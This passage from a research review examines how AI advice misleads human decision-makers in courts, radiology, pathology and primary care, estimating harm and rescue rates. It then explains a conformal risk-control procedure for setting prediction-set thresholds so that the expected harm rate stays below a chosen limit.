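Recommendations can change decisions without changing the error rate. The judge's decisions matched the recommendations in 69.9% of cases when she did not see them and 75.5% when she did, so seeing them changed at least 5.6% of her decisions. With only two options, every change either corrects an error or creates one. If the error rate stayed the same, half of the changes created errors, which implies a harm rate of at least 2.8%. This figure is rough because the 5.6-point difference has a standard error of 2.0 points and the error rate may have changed slightly.

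Evidence from other courts is mixed. The review *Man and machine* (2026) concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, cite one trial with a much larger effect, in which a simple risk tool combined with telephone reminders raised the share of defendants released without bail from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed court dates. But that trial can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the reminders.

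Another limit of the Wisconsin method is that it counts bail as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved without it, even if they would also have misbehaved with it. The researchers acknowledge that the right decision may depend on how the person would behave in both cases, but accounting for both would require stronger assumptions.

Asking the judge for an initial decision would not complete the four-group table either. If she changed from bail to release after seeing the recommendation, the arrestee's behaviour would show whether the change was a mistake. If she changed from release to bail, researchers could not observe how the arrestee would have behaved if released, so they could not identify the cases in which she was wrongly persuaded to impose bail.

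### What a report should state

A report of such a study should state:

- the four-group table with numbers of cases, if the design allows one, and otherwise both accuracies and the range they allow for the harm rate
- the same figures separately for cases with right and wrong advice
- how many answers changed from right to wrong, and from wrong to right, when people decided twice without the system
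- whether people saw the advice before or after giving their own answer, and which order they would follow in practice
- how often the system was wrong in the study and how often it is wrong in use, and whether the researchers invented any of the errors
- who set the true answers, and whether they had seen the system's output
- how many cases have no known outcome, and which decisions left them without one

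## How often people are misled, and when

Wrong advice turns a right decision into a wrong one only if the person would have been right alone, the system is wrong, and the person follows it. The harm rate from wrong advice is therefore

**H = P(right alone, system wrong) × share of these cases in which the person follows the system**

and the rescue rate from right advice is

**R = P(wrong alone, system right) × share of these cases in which the person follows the system**

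Suppose a person is right 80% of the time alone, the system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, she sides with the system half the time. She is right and the system is wrong in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of cases, so the harm rate is 4%. She is wrong and the system is right in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, so the rescue rate is 9%. Her accuracy rises by 5 points.

The table changes one part of this example at a time.

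| | Harm rate | Rescue rate | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, follows half the time | 4% | 9% | 5 |
| System errs only where she would also be wrong | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| System errs only where she would be right | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Independent errors, always follows | 8% | 18% | 10 |
| Follows 70% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice | 1.6% | 12.6% | 11 |
| Follows 40% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice | 6.4% | 7.2% | 0.8 |
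| She is right 95% of the time alone, follows half the time | 4.75% | 2.25% | −2.5 |

The gain is 5 points in each of the first three rows, although the harm rate varies from 0 to 5%. This is because the share of cases where only the system is right, minus the share where only the person is right, always equals the difference between their accuracies. If she follows right and wrong advice equally often, then

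**accuracy gain = share of disagreements in which she follows × (system's accuracy − her accuracy)**

The overlap between their errors has dropped out. It affects how many people the system harms, but not how much it helps on average.

If she always follows the system, the average gain doubles to 10 points, but she also gets wrong a tenth of the questions she would have got right alone. She can avoid most of this harm only if she can tell good advice from bad. In the fifth row she does this well enough to be right 91% of the time, more often than she or the system could be alone.

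### Counting the right answers that people gave up

In the study of pathology experts by Rosbach and colleagues, 38 of the 560 aided judgements went from right to wrong after wrong advice, and 29 went from wrong to right after right advice. The experts rarely replaced their own estimate with the program's. A statistical model of their final answers gave a weight of 0.55 to their first estimate and 0.44 to the program's, so their final answers fell roughly halfway between the two. Even this partial shift can make a right answer wrong. If an expert correctly puts a sample above the 25% threshold with an estimate of 30%, and the program estimates 10%, moving halfway gives 20%, which is below the threshold.

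Splitting the difference also helps explain how the program could reduce the average error while harming more judgements than it rescued. If the true figure is 60% and an expert moves from 80% to 70%, the error halves but the decision stays the same. A judgement can be harmed or rescued only if the estimate crosses the decision threshold.

Kahn and colleagues compared people's answers before and after AI advice. West Point cadets and members of the public had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The advice was right about half the time. On the easier aircraft, wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in 20 of 516 trials with cadets (3.9%) and 143 of 1,592 trials with the public (9.0%).

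These totals include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice is wrong, the researchers' model predicts that cadets would follow it in 8.3% of their answers and the public in 18.2%. If the system were wrong 5% of the time and people responded in the same way, the harm rates would be about 0.4% for cadets and 0.9% for the public. But earlier experiments suggest that people may follow wrong suggestions more readily when errors are rare.

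The higher rates in Milan (34%) and in the Spanish courtroom experiment (at least 23%) also come only from cases where the advice was wrong. They are closer to the public's 18.2% than to the harm rates of 3% to 9%.

Older reviews report similar figures. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which found that clinicians gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion at rates of 6% to 11%. Most of the underlying studies involved yes-or-no decisions and tasks without images. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera for the estimate that wrong advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would be wrong 20% of the time would be wrong about 25% of the time with wrong advice. The estimate measures the net change in errors, so it doesn't count the individual answers that changed.

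### Falls in accuracy when the advice is wrong

Most experiments compare average accuracy instead of tracking individual answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely. Incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below the level without AI, so it must have caused some wrong decisions that would otherwise have been right.

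*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Depending on the condition, they worked alone, saw the AI's estimate of how likely an emergency was, saw its annotations on the patient's data, or saw both.

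Participants performed 53–67% better than they did alone when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Better performance meant more concern for patients who had an emergency and less for those who didn't. If the score is the difference between these two ratings, a 100% fall means that participants no longer distinguished the two groups, and a larger fall means that they worried more about the patients without an emergency. The percentages can't be converted into a harm rate because nobody had to give a right or wrong answer.

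The experiment shows why it matters whether the person and the algorithm err on the same cases. The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants handled easily alone, and participants often misjudged these cases when they saw its misleading predictions. This resembles the third row of the table, where the system errs only on cases the person would have got right.

A person who agrees with a wrong suggestion was not necessarily misled by it, because they might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to measure how often that happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI program listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions only in a randomly chosen portion.

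When the program's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see the suggestion and in 38.8% where they couldn't. So most of the agreement would probably have occurred without the advice. One possible reason is that the program received only the answers to the doctor's questions, so a doctor who was pursuing a wrong diagnosis may have led the program to suggest it too.

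The remaining difference of 17 points could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Even if it is real, it doesn't equal the harm rate, because some of the doctors who adopted the program's mistake might otherwise have made a different one. On average, the program helped. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% without, a gain of 12.3 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the program.

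Other experiments compare correct advice with wrong advice and have no group that works alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best known of these, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

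| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls overstate the harm compared with working alone. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions. Then about 20 points of their 60-point fall would come from losing the help that right suggestions gave, and about 40 points would be the minimum harm rate on the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

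The same problem affects a trial of doctors in Pakistan who had training in AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for the trial in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial itself. All the doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT on six cases. One group's advice had no errors, while the other group's had deliberate errors in three of the cases.

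According to the newsletter AI-Rx, mean diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with advice that contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, accuracy on the altered cases was about 23 percentage points lower in the group given flawed advice. Both groups had AI advice, although the newsletter presents the difference as an effect of exposure to AI. Doctors given the flawed advice may still have done better than they would have alone.

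### Skill and experience

Skilled people are more often right on their own, so there are more cases in which wrong advice could mislead them. But they may also be better at resisting it.

Early evidence that decision support can mislead people who would have been right alone came from programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises a 2013 analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues. The marks raised sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, by 1.6 percentage points for the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy images, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six who were best. If the estimate for those six is accurate, the program misled them on at least 14.5% of the cancers when they would have been right alone.

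Part of the fall may have been regression to the mean, if the researchers chose the best readers from the same unaided results they used as the baseline. But other studies have also found that experts gain little. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. In the ear study, the professors had the smallest gain and the highest harm rate.

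Experienced people also appear to rely less on advice. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were still right on 45.5% of the mammograms for which they received wrong advice, more than twice the share for inexperienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, where the expert ignored the program, to 1, where the expert adopted its estimate. Reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up through four levels of experience, from under five years to over 15, a difference of 0.18 between the lowest and highest levels. However, only two of the 28 experts had under five years of experience.

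The two effects of skill can cancel out. Suppose a novice is right 60% of the time alone and follows the system in 60% of disagreements, while an expert is right 95% of the time and follows it in 40%. With a system that is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors, the results are:

| | Harm rate | Rescue rate | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3.6% | 21.6% | 18.0 |
| Expert | 3.8% | 1.8% | −2.0 |

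The system harms the novice and the expert at almost the same rate, but overall it helps the novice greatly and makes the expert slightly worse. So a hospital that wants to limit harm to patients can't assume that its most experienced doctors need the least protection.

Training may reduce harm, but the comparison between cadets and the public is only weak evidence for this. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice because of their military education. But the cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. Many of the public's correct answers were therefore probably guesses, and people have little reason to stick with a guess when advice contradicts it.

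The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. But a score from five practice rounds is a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took part in 2025, and the members of the public, who came from nine countries, took part in 2022.

### Time pressure and confidence

Time pressure might make people follow advice more often because they have less time to check it. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by giving the pathology experts a ten-second countdown on half the images. Average reliance on the program rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a small increase that chance would not easily explain. The harm rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 judgements in each condition.

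Under time pressure, the harmed judgements were an average of 27.8 percentage points from the truth, compared with 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each condition had only 19 harmed judgements, which varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The countdown also made the experts less accurate when they worked alone. Their average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points. When they used the program, it rose from 11.7 to 12.2, which was not a statistically significant change. So a program may be most useful when people are short of time, even if they then rely on it more. Rosbach and colleagues note that other experiments have had conflicting results on whether time pressure increases reliance, and that a countdown may not reproduce the pressure in a clinic well, since that usually comes from having too many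 cases.

Confidence in an unaided answer seems to offer some protection. Experts who were more confident in their first estimate relied slightly less on the program, although this result was only borderline statistically significant. Experts who were more confident in their aided answer relied on the program more. This does not show that confidence causes reliance, since an expert who moves towards the program's estimate may feel more confident because the two now agree.

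The experts' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when they had the program. Some doctors may therefore feel surer of a wrong answer with a system than they would have felt about the right answer alone, so a hospital can't rely on doctors' doubts to find the cases in which the system misled them.

### Explanations and labels

An explanation could reduce harm by helping people spot a mistake, or increase it by making the mistake more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of advice from GPT-4 in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to receive one kind of advice or none, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from descriptions and scans.

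The first kind gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short reason for each. The third gave one diagnosis and explained the reasoning step by step.

| Advice | Model's top diagnosis wrong | Accuracy gain over no advice (points) | Radiologist gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 25% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
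| List of five | 35% | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 12.2 | 30% |

The last column shows how often the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as the system when the system's top diagnosis was wrong. Where it shows a range, the two figures are for cases with a correct and an incorrect explanation. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

Multiplying the first and last columns gives the share of all cases in which a radiologist repeated the model's top mistake: about 6% with step-by-step reasoning, 6–8% with a diagnosis only, and 22–28% with the list. These figures are upper limits on the harm from adopting that mistake, because some radiologists would have made it alone, as the Spanish family doctors often did. Each radiologist was in only one group, so the experiment can't show how many gave up a right answer.

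The advice with step-by-step reasoning was also right more often, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage came from the explanation itself. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit from it. The results on wrong advice come from only four to seven cases in each group.

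Results from other experiments are mixed on whether explanations help. With the heatmap in the Milan study, radiologists abandoned roughly half as many correct readings. But in the nursing experiment, annotations on the patient's data made little difference when participants also saw a prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) notes that performance collapsed even when the annotations did not support the wrong prediction. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had.

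Whether people are misled may depend more on how easily they can check an answer than on whether the system explains it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. A heatmap points a radiologist to a part of the image that she can inspect. A list of plausible diseases may give her less to check, and its order may encourage her to pick the first one. This is only a possible explanation, since no experiment described here varied the ease of checking while keeping the advice the same.

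Telling people that advice comes from an AI seems to matter less. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it carried an AI label. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. Kahn and colleagues also found only small differences. The public changed 12.1% of their answers after advice from an AI and 11.1% after advice from a human analyst, while cadets changed 6.5% and 6.1%.

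A statement about how well the adviser had been tested had a larger effect on the cadets. They changed 8.5% of their answers when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the statement is true. In the experiment, the statement had no connection with whether the advice was right, so it couldn't help the cadets decide which advice to reject. A hospital that advertises a system's high accuracy may likewise make its doctors more willing to accept the system's suggestions, whether right or wrong.

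### Right advice that people ignore

People also reject correct advice. When this leaves a wrong answer uncorrected, it doesn't count as harm, but it reduces the number of mistakes the system corrects, and so the benefit that could offset the harm it causes.

Kahn and colleagues report that participants ignored right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. By their count, cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and followed wrong advice in 3.9%, while the public did so in 45.1% and 9.0%. They say these counts cover advice that contradicted the participant's first answer.

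The 44–45% is probably far too high as a measure of how often people ignore advice that would have corrected them. The 236 cadets each judged five easier aircraft and received AI advice on about four ninths of them, or about 524 trials. The reported total of 516 must therefore include nearly every trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received right advice and kept the same answer would then seem to count as having rejected it. If the figures didn't include such cases, they would mean that cadets rejected almost nine out of ten pieces of right advice.

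Better evidence comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial that tested whether a language model improved doctors' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports the results. Fifty doctors worked through up to six cases each, using either the usual reference sources alone or those sources and the model. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

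The doctors with the model evidently failed to use much of the information it could have provided. Some may have rejected good suggestions, and others may have asked questions that produced worse answers than the researchers got. We can infer little from the small average difference about how often the model misled doctors who would have been right alone.

Doctors may also be less easily swayed in ordinary practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients, in which researchers tested whether doctors had just copied the assessments of a chatbot called PreA. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes as a whole would probably have looked much the same if PreA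 had misled doctors about a few patients in every hundred.

The language model trials by Cusacovich, Spitzer, Qazi, Goh and their colleagues all used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have surpassed. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but doctors might also check it less carefully. The harm rate could rise or fall, because it depends on how often the system is wrong and how often people follow its wrong advice.

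For the same reason, a general warning to distrust the system reduces the benefit of its advice along with the harm. In the first example, suppose a warning makes the person follow the system in a quarter of disagreements instead of half. The harm rate falls from 4% to 2%, but the rescue rate also falls, from 9% to 4.5%, and the accuracy gain halves to 2.5 points. If she instead became more sceptical only when the advice was wrong, the harm rate would still fall to 2%, but the gain would rise to 7 points.

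## Setting prediction sets so that harm stays below a limit

A general warning makes people follow both good and bad advice less often. A designer who gives people a list of candidate answers can limit harm more directly by changing the threshold λ, which determines the list's length. Straitouri and colleagues show how to use past unaided decisions to choose λ so that the expected harm rate stays at or below a limit α. Their guarantee assumes counterfactual monotonicity, which means that a person who would be right alone will also be right with the list if it contains the true answer.

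### Why the person must choose from the list

Suppose 100 people look at a noisy photograph of a bear. Alone, 60 say "bear", 25 say "dog", 10 say "cat" and 5 say something else. If they must choose from a list with only "bear" and "dog", the last 15 people have to change their answers. If those 15 divide between "bear" and "dog" in the same proportion as the other 85, about 11 of them choose "bear", and 71 people are right instead of 60. But if the list contains only "dog" and "cat", everyone is wrong, and the system has harmed the 60 people who recognised the bear.

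Requiring people to choose from the list raises average accuracy when the lists correct more errors than they cause. In the earlier archive of 1,000 cases, the list left out the true answer in 20 cases that the person got right alone and included it in 200 cases that the person got wrong alone. Under counterfactual monotonicity, accuracy rises if the list corrects more than 20 of those 200 errors.

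Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez gave some participants an extra option, "Other", which let them name any answer if they disagreed with the list. These participants were less accurate than those who had to choose from the list, at every setting that performed reasonably well. When the list left out the true answer, people with the extra option sometimes found it anyway, but this happened less often than wrong answers when the list included the true one.

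That comparison only partly explains the result, because some of those wrong answers were on the list and a forced choice would not have prevented them. The result also concerns average accuracy, and the researchers did not compare harm rates. The extra option could still reduce harm, since a person who recognises the bear can say so. Their participants were less accurate alone (76.0%) than the classifier (84.8%), so they had limited ability to tell when the list was wrong. Specialists might make better use of the option.

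### Choosing the threshold

The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect n cases with known true answers, and record what a person decided in each case without the system. The classifier must not have trained on these cases.
2. For each value of λ, build the lists that the system would have shown. Count the cases in which the person was right but the true answer is not on the list.
3. Use the smallest λ for which (count + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

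Under counterfactual monotonicity, step 2 counts exactly the cases that the system would have harmed.

With an archive of 120 cases and a limit of 5%, the number of harmed cases plus one can be at most 0.05 × 121 = 6.05, so the designer can accept up to five harmed cases. With a limit of 1%, that total can be at most 1.21, so the designer can't accept any.

To find λ, the designer can look at the scores the classifier gave the true answers. An answer with score s joins the list when λ reaches 1 − s. Suppose these are the six lowest scores among the cases that people got right alone, and that none of these answers was the classifier's top choice.

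| Score of the true answer | λ at which it joins the list |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.12 | 0.88 |

The 5% limit lets the designer leave out the first five answers, so λ is 0.88 and the lists contain every answer that scores at least 0.12. The 1% limit requires all six, so λ is 0.998 and the lists contain every answer that scores at least 0.002, which could be nearly all of them for a blurred image. With an archive this small, a single unusual case can make the system almost useless.

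The archive needs a minimum number of cases, which depends on the limit α. Even if the count is zero, 1/(n + 1) must be at most α, so a 1% limit needs at least 99 cases and a 5% limit needs at least 19. With fewer cases, no threshold passes step 3, and people have to decide alone.

### Why the formula adds 1

The formula comes from conformal risk control, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues for keeping the expected loss on a new case below a limit. Straitouri and colleagues adapted the method by making the loss depend on the person's unaided decision as well as the list and the true answer.

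We can see why this works by supposing that the designer could add the next case to the archive of n cases before choosing the threshold λ. If all the cases come from the same source and their order carries no information, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. A threshold that harms at most a share α of the n + 1 cases therefore harms the next one with a probability of at most α.

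The designer doesn't know the next case yet, so the added 1 in the formula counts it as harmed, the worst possible outcome. The resulting λ is at least as high as the one the designer would have chosen with full information. A higher λ only adds answers to the lists, so under counterfactual monotonicity it can't increase the harm.

The correction matters most for small archives and strict limits. Without it, a designer with 120 cases and a 1% limit would accept one harmed case, because 1/120 is below 1%. If no two scores tie, the expected harm rate would then be 2/121, or about 1.7%. The smallest threshold that passes on one archive is likely to do slightly worse on new cases, because the designer chose it to fit that archive.

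The n in the formula should be the number of independent cases. If seven doctors each judge the same 120 images, their 840 decisions are not independent, because a classifier that scores the true answer badly on one image can lead to harm in all seven decisions about it. The hospital can instead use the share of doctors harmed on each image as the loss and set n to 120.

Even with the added 1, the guarantee only limits the harm rate averaged over all the archives the designer might have collected. The λ chosen at any one hospital may be too low. With 120 cases per archive and no ties, the true harm rate exceeds a 1% limit for about 30% of archives and a 5% limit for about 44%, but lower rates for the other archives keep the average within the limit.

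A hospital that has only one archive may want more assurance than that. To be 95% confident that the harm rate is no higher than 5%, it could accept at most one harmed case out of 120, rather than five. For a 1% limit with the same confidence, it would need at least 299 cases, and with 299 it could accept no harmed cases. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which deals with clinical decisions, credits Gurram with distinguishing statements about average risk from guarantees that hold with high confidence. A hospital that announces a harm limit should say which of the two it means.

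The procedure can also give some errors more weight, although Straitouri and colleagues treat all errors as equally harmful. If the weight depends only on the true diagnosis, the designer replaces the count of harmed cases with their total weight, and the added 1 with the largest possible weight. If a missed melanoma has weight 10 and every other error has weight 1, a limit of 0.05 per case requires at least 199 cases, since 10/(n + 1) must be at most 0.05.

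### A lower and an upper threshold

A designer who doesn't want to rely on counterfactual monotonicity can use the upper limit that follows from the weaker interventional form. It is the sum of two shares:

- cases where the person was right alone and the true answer is missing
- cases where the person was wrong alone and the true answer is on the list

Raising λ adds answers to the lists, so the first share falls and the second rises. Conformal risk control requires a loss that only rises or only falls as λ increases, so Straitouri and colleagues divide the limit α into two parts and control each share separately. They use the first part to set a lower threshold by the procedure above. They use the second part to set an upper threshold, the largest λ for which (second count + 1)/(n + 1) is at most that part of α. The designer may use any λ between the two thresholds.

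At one value of λ, the archive of 1,000 cases has counts of 20 and 200. Adding 1 to each count and to the number of cases gives shares of 21/1,001 and 201/1,001, or about 2.1% and 20.1%. That λ therefore qualifies only if the limit is at least about 22.2% and is divided so that each part covers its share.

No λ qualifies if the lower threshold is above the upper one. The upper threshold may also not exist, because the second count can be too high even at λ = 0, where the list contains only the classifier's top answer. The second count is then the number of cases in which the classifier is right and the person is wrong. As a share of all cases, this is at least as large as the difference between their accuracies. A classifier that is 10 points more accurate than the person therefore cannot meet a 5% limit by this method, however large the archive.

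With VGG19 and the noisiest photographs in the experiments, the two shares added up to about 23% at every threshold. So a designer who relied only on the weaker assumption could not have certified any λ for a limit of 1% or 5%, even though λ = 1 causes no harm.

### Tests on noisy photographs

Straitouri and colleagues tested their main procedure on two sets of human decisions. The first, ImageNet16H, contains 32,431 unaided decisions by 145 people. Its creators started with 1,200 photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects in 16 categories and made four versions of each with different amounts of noise. Straitouri and colleagues left out the noisiest version, on which people did poorly, and tested five classifiers on the other three.

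| Noise level | People alone | VGG19 | DenseNet161 | ResNet152 | GoogleNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 89.1% | 89.2% | 80.4% | 80.2% | 78.4% |
| 95 | 86.0% | 88.0% | 86.8% | 77.3% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 84.6% | 83.0% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 69.1% |

In each test, the researchers used a random tenth of the photographs to choose the thresholds and the rest to estimate harm and accuracy. They repeated this 50 times for limits of 1% and 5%.

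Every threshold below 1 caused some harm. At λ = 0, people must accept the classifier's answer, so for VGG19 at noise level 110, the 23% mentioned above is the share of photographs on which only the person or only the classifier was right. Since VGG19 was 7.5 points more accurate than people, it alone must have been right on about 15% of the photographs, and people alone on about 8%, which is the harm rate. AlexNet was less accurate than people at every noise level, so at λ = 0 it would have harmed at least 8% of decisions at noise level 110 and nearly 12% at level 80.

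Straitouri and colleagues conclude that restricting people's choices can make them more accurate than either they or the classifier would be alone, but inevitably causes some harm. The claim that harm is inevitable goes beyond the evidence, because a classifier that never gave the true answer a very low score could shorten some lists of choices without harming anyone, at least under counterfactual monotonicity.

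The procedure usually selected only thresholds that met the limit, but it often rejected others that would also have met it. Larger archives reduced this problem. The main results were similar when the researchers built the lists with a more complex rule that used each answer's rank as well as the classifier's scores.

At noise level 110, the most accurate threshold broke the 1% limit, so meeting the limit meant giving up some accuracy, though probably not much. In their tests with larger archives, Straitouri and colleagues note that thresholds with a harm rate close to 1% happened to be the most accurate, which suggests that the best threshold broke the limit only narrowly. If so, a designer whose lists harm 5% or 8% of decisions could raise λ to both reduce harm and improve accuracy. Accuracy would start to fall only when the designer tried to push harm below about 1%.

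The researchers found hardly any trade-off on the two easier sets of photographs. People made fewer errors on these photographs, so shorter lists had fewer errors to correct, and a designer would have lost little accuracy by keeping the lists long.

### How the tests measured accuracy and harm

ImageNet16H contains no decisions made with lists, so the researchers simulated them. They recorded how often people confused each pair of categories, separately for easier and harder photographs. A statistical model used these figures to predict what people would choose from a shorter list. When a list removes an answer, the model divides that answer's share among the remaining answers in proportion to how often people chose them, as in the example of the bear. The model can't represent a person who would have said "bear" without a list but finds "dog" more convincing when the list contains only those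 two.

The second dataset is a better test because it contains real choices from lists. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected its 194,407 decisions from 2,751 people, using the photographs at noise level 110. These are the same decisions used to test interventional monotonicity. The simulated and real accuracies differed somewhat but followed the same trend, and the real choices also showed a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

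The harm figures in both sets of tests depend on counterfactual monotonicity, so they leave out people who would have been right alone but chose wrongly from a list that contained the answer. The tests support the statistical part of the guarantee, that a threshold chosen on one group of photographs will usually work on others, but they do not independently check how often lists mislead people.

The same dataset shows how a designer could find the most accurate threshold with relatively few decisions. An archive of 120 cases gives at most 120 thresholds to compare. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez use counterfactual monotonicity to learn about many of them from one answer. If a person chooses correctly from a list, she would also have been right with any shorter list that contains the true answer. If she chooses wrongly although the true answer is there, she would also have been wrong with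 any longer list. The designer can therefore start with the middle threshold and halve the remaining ones after each decision, which gives a result for all 120 after about seven decisions.

This search optimizes only for accuracy, but a designer can combine it with a harm limit. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, every threshold above the one from step 3 also meets the limit, so the designer can search among those. The search seems fairly robust when this assumption fails. For every photograph, the researchers shuffled right and wrong answers among the lists that contained the truth, and one version of the search still found a threshold with accuracy only 3.8% below the best. They did not test whether the harm limit is equally robust.

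### People, groups and conditions outside the guarantee

A 5% limit applies to the average over all people and cases, so a particular patient's chance of harm can be higher than 5%. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that no method of this kind can guarantee a given coverage (the probability that the list contains the true answer) for each case without assumptions about how the data arise. They note that some applied papers nevertheless say the lists give "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

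The average can also hide a badly affected group. Suppose a system harms 30 of 900 patients with common skin tones and 20 of 100 with a rare one. The overall harm rate is 5%, but the rate in the smaller group is 20%. The designer could choose a separate threshold for each group, but every group would need its own archive, with at least 99 cases for a 1% limit. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* reports results for subgroups as well as for everyone together, which at least makes such differences visible.

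Rare diagnoses have a similar problem, because a classifier that has seen few examples of a disease may give it a low score and leave it off the list. In simulations, *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) found that an adjusted rule for building lists raised accuracy on the categories where it was lowest and reduced it only slightly on those where it was highest. A designer who limits only the average harm has little reason to accept this trade-off, because rare diagnoses add few cases to the average.

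The guarantee also assumes that future cases and people resemble those in the archive. It could fail if a hospital bought a new scanner or hired more skilled doctors, who would be right alone more often and so have more right answers that the lists could remove. Hullman and colleagues describe two ways to deal with such changes. One gives more weight to the archived cases that resemble the new ones, and the other adjusts the threshold as errors appear.

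Adjusting a harm limit in this way is harder than adjusting coverage. The hospital needs only the eventual diagnosis to check whether a list left out the true answer. It also needs the doctor's unaided answer to check whether the omission harmed the decision, and it stops collecting those answers once every doctor uses the system. It could keep the archive current by having doctors decide a random share of cases without the lists.

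Wrong entries in the archive can also lead the designer to undercount harm. Suppose a doctor correctly diagnosed psoriasis, but the archive records the classifier's mistaken answer, eczema, as correct. The doctor then appears to have been wrong and the list appears to include the true answer, so step 2 doesn't count the case. If three of the 120 archived cases are missed this way and the designer finds the permitted five, the real count is eight and the formula would give 9/121, or 7.4%, instead of 5%. Random errors lower the count less when there are many possible answers. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong at random, the count falls by only about a twentieth.

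### How people use the lists

Hullman and colleagues point out that a list doesn't show how credible each answer is, so people have to find their own way to choose among the answers. They cite work by Kiyani and colleagues showing that such lists are ideal for someone who wants the best worst-case result. A doctor who wants to be right as often as possible may also need the probability of each answer.

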